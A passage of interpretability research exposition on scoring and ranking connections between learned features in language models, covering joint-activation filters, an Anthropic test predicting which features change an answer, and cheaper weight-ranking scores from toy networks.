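$V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are their activations. If the two features are never active together, the score is zero however large the weight is. But the score also misses inhibition. It doesn't count the effect of weights that keep the line-break feature off at other whitespace, because the feature isn't active there. The effectiveness measure avoids this by recalculating the target feature's activation without the weight.

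In May 2026, Anthropic researchers ran a small test of whether such rankings help predict what a feature does. In one example, two features that both seemed to represent green were active when the model was asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature's strongest connections under TWERA were to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the code for green.

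The researchers then gave a language model ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change a given answer. Its error score, where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, was 0.46 when it was given only the texts that most activate each feature, and 0.38 when it was also given the connections. This is a modest gain on only ten groups. The test had no condition with connections ranked by raw weight, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the data on joint activity.

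For query–key pairs, the equivalent would multiply $s_{ij}$ by the average of $z_i z_j$ over pairs of positions where the key comes at or before the query. Kamath and colleagues' single-prompt rankings already include both activations, and *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains a mask on real text to select which pairs to keep. Joint activity is only a first filter, because a pair can be active often and add a lot to a score without changing where the head attends or what the model predicts.

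Measuring the effect of every weight is infeasible for large models. In their toy networks, Olah and colleagues tried scores that take less compute, based on weight size, average effect and frequency of use. These scores looked promising for finding the weights that contribute most to performance, but less promising for finding every useful weight.

Any such ranking also depends on the text used to calculate it. Two features that never occur together in ordinary text may occur together in a prompt written to confuse the model, and the interference weight between them would then have an effect. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. They think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when checking a model's alignment, but they are not yet convinced.
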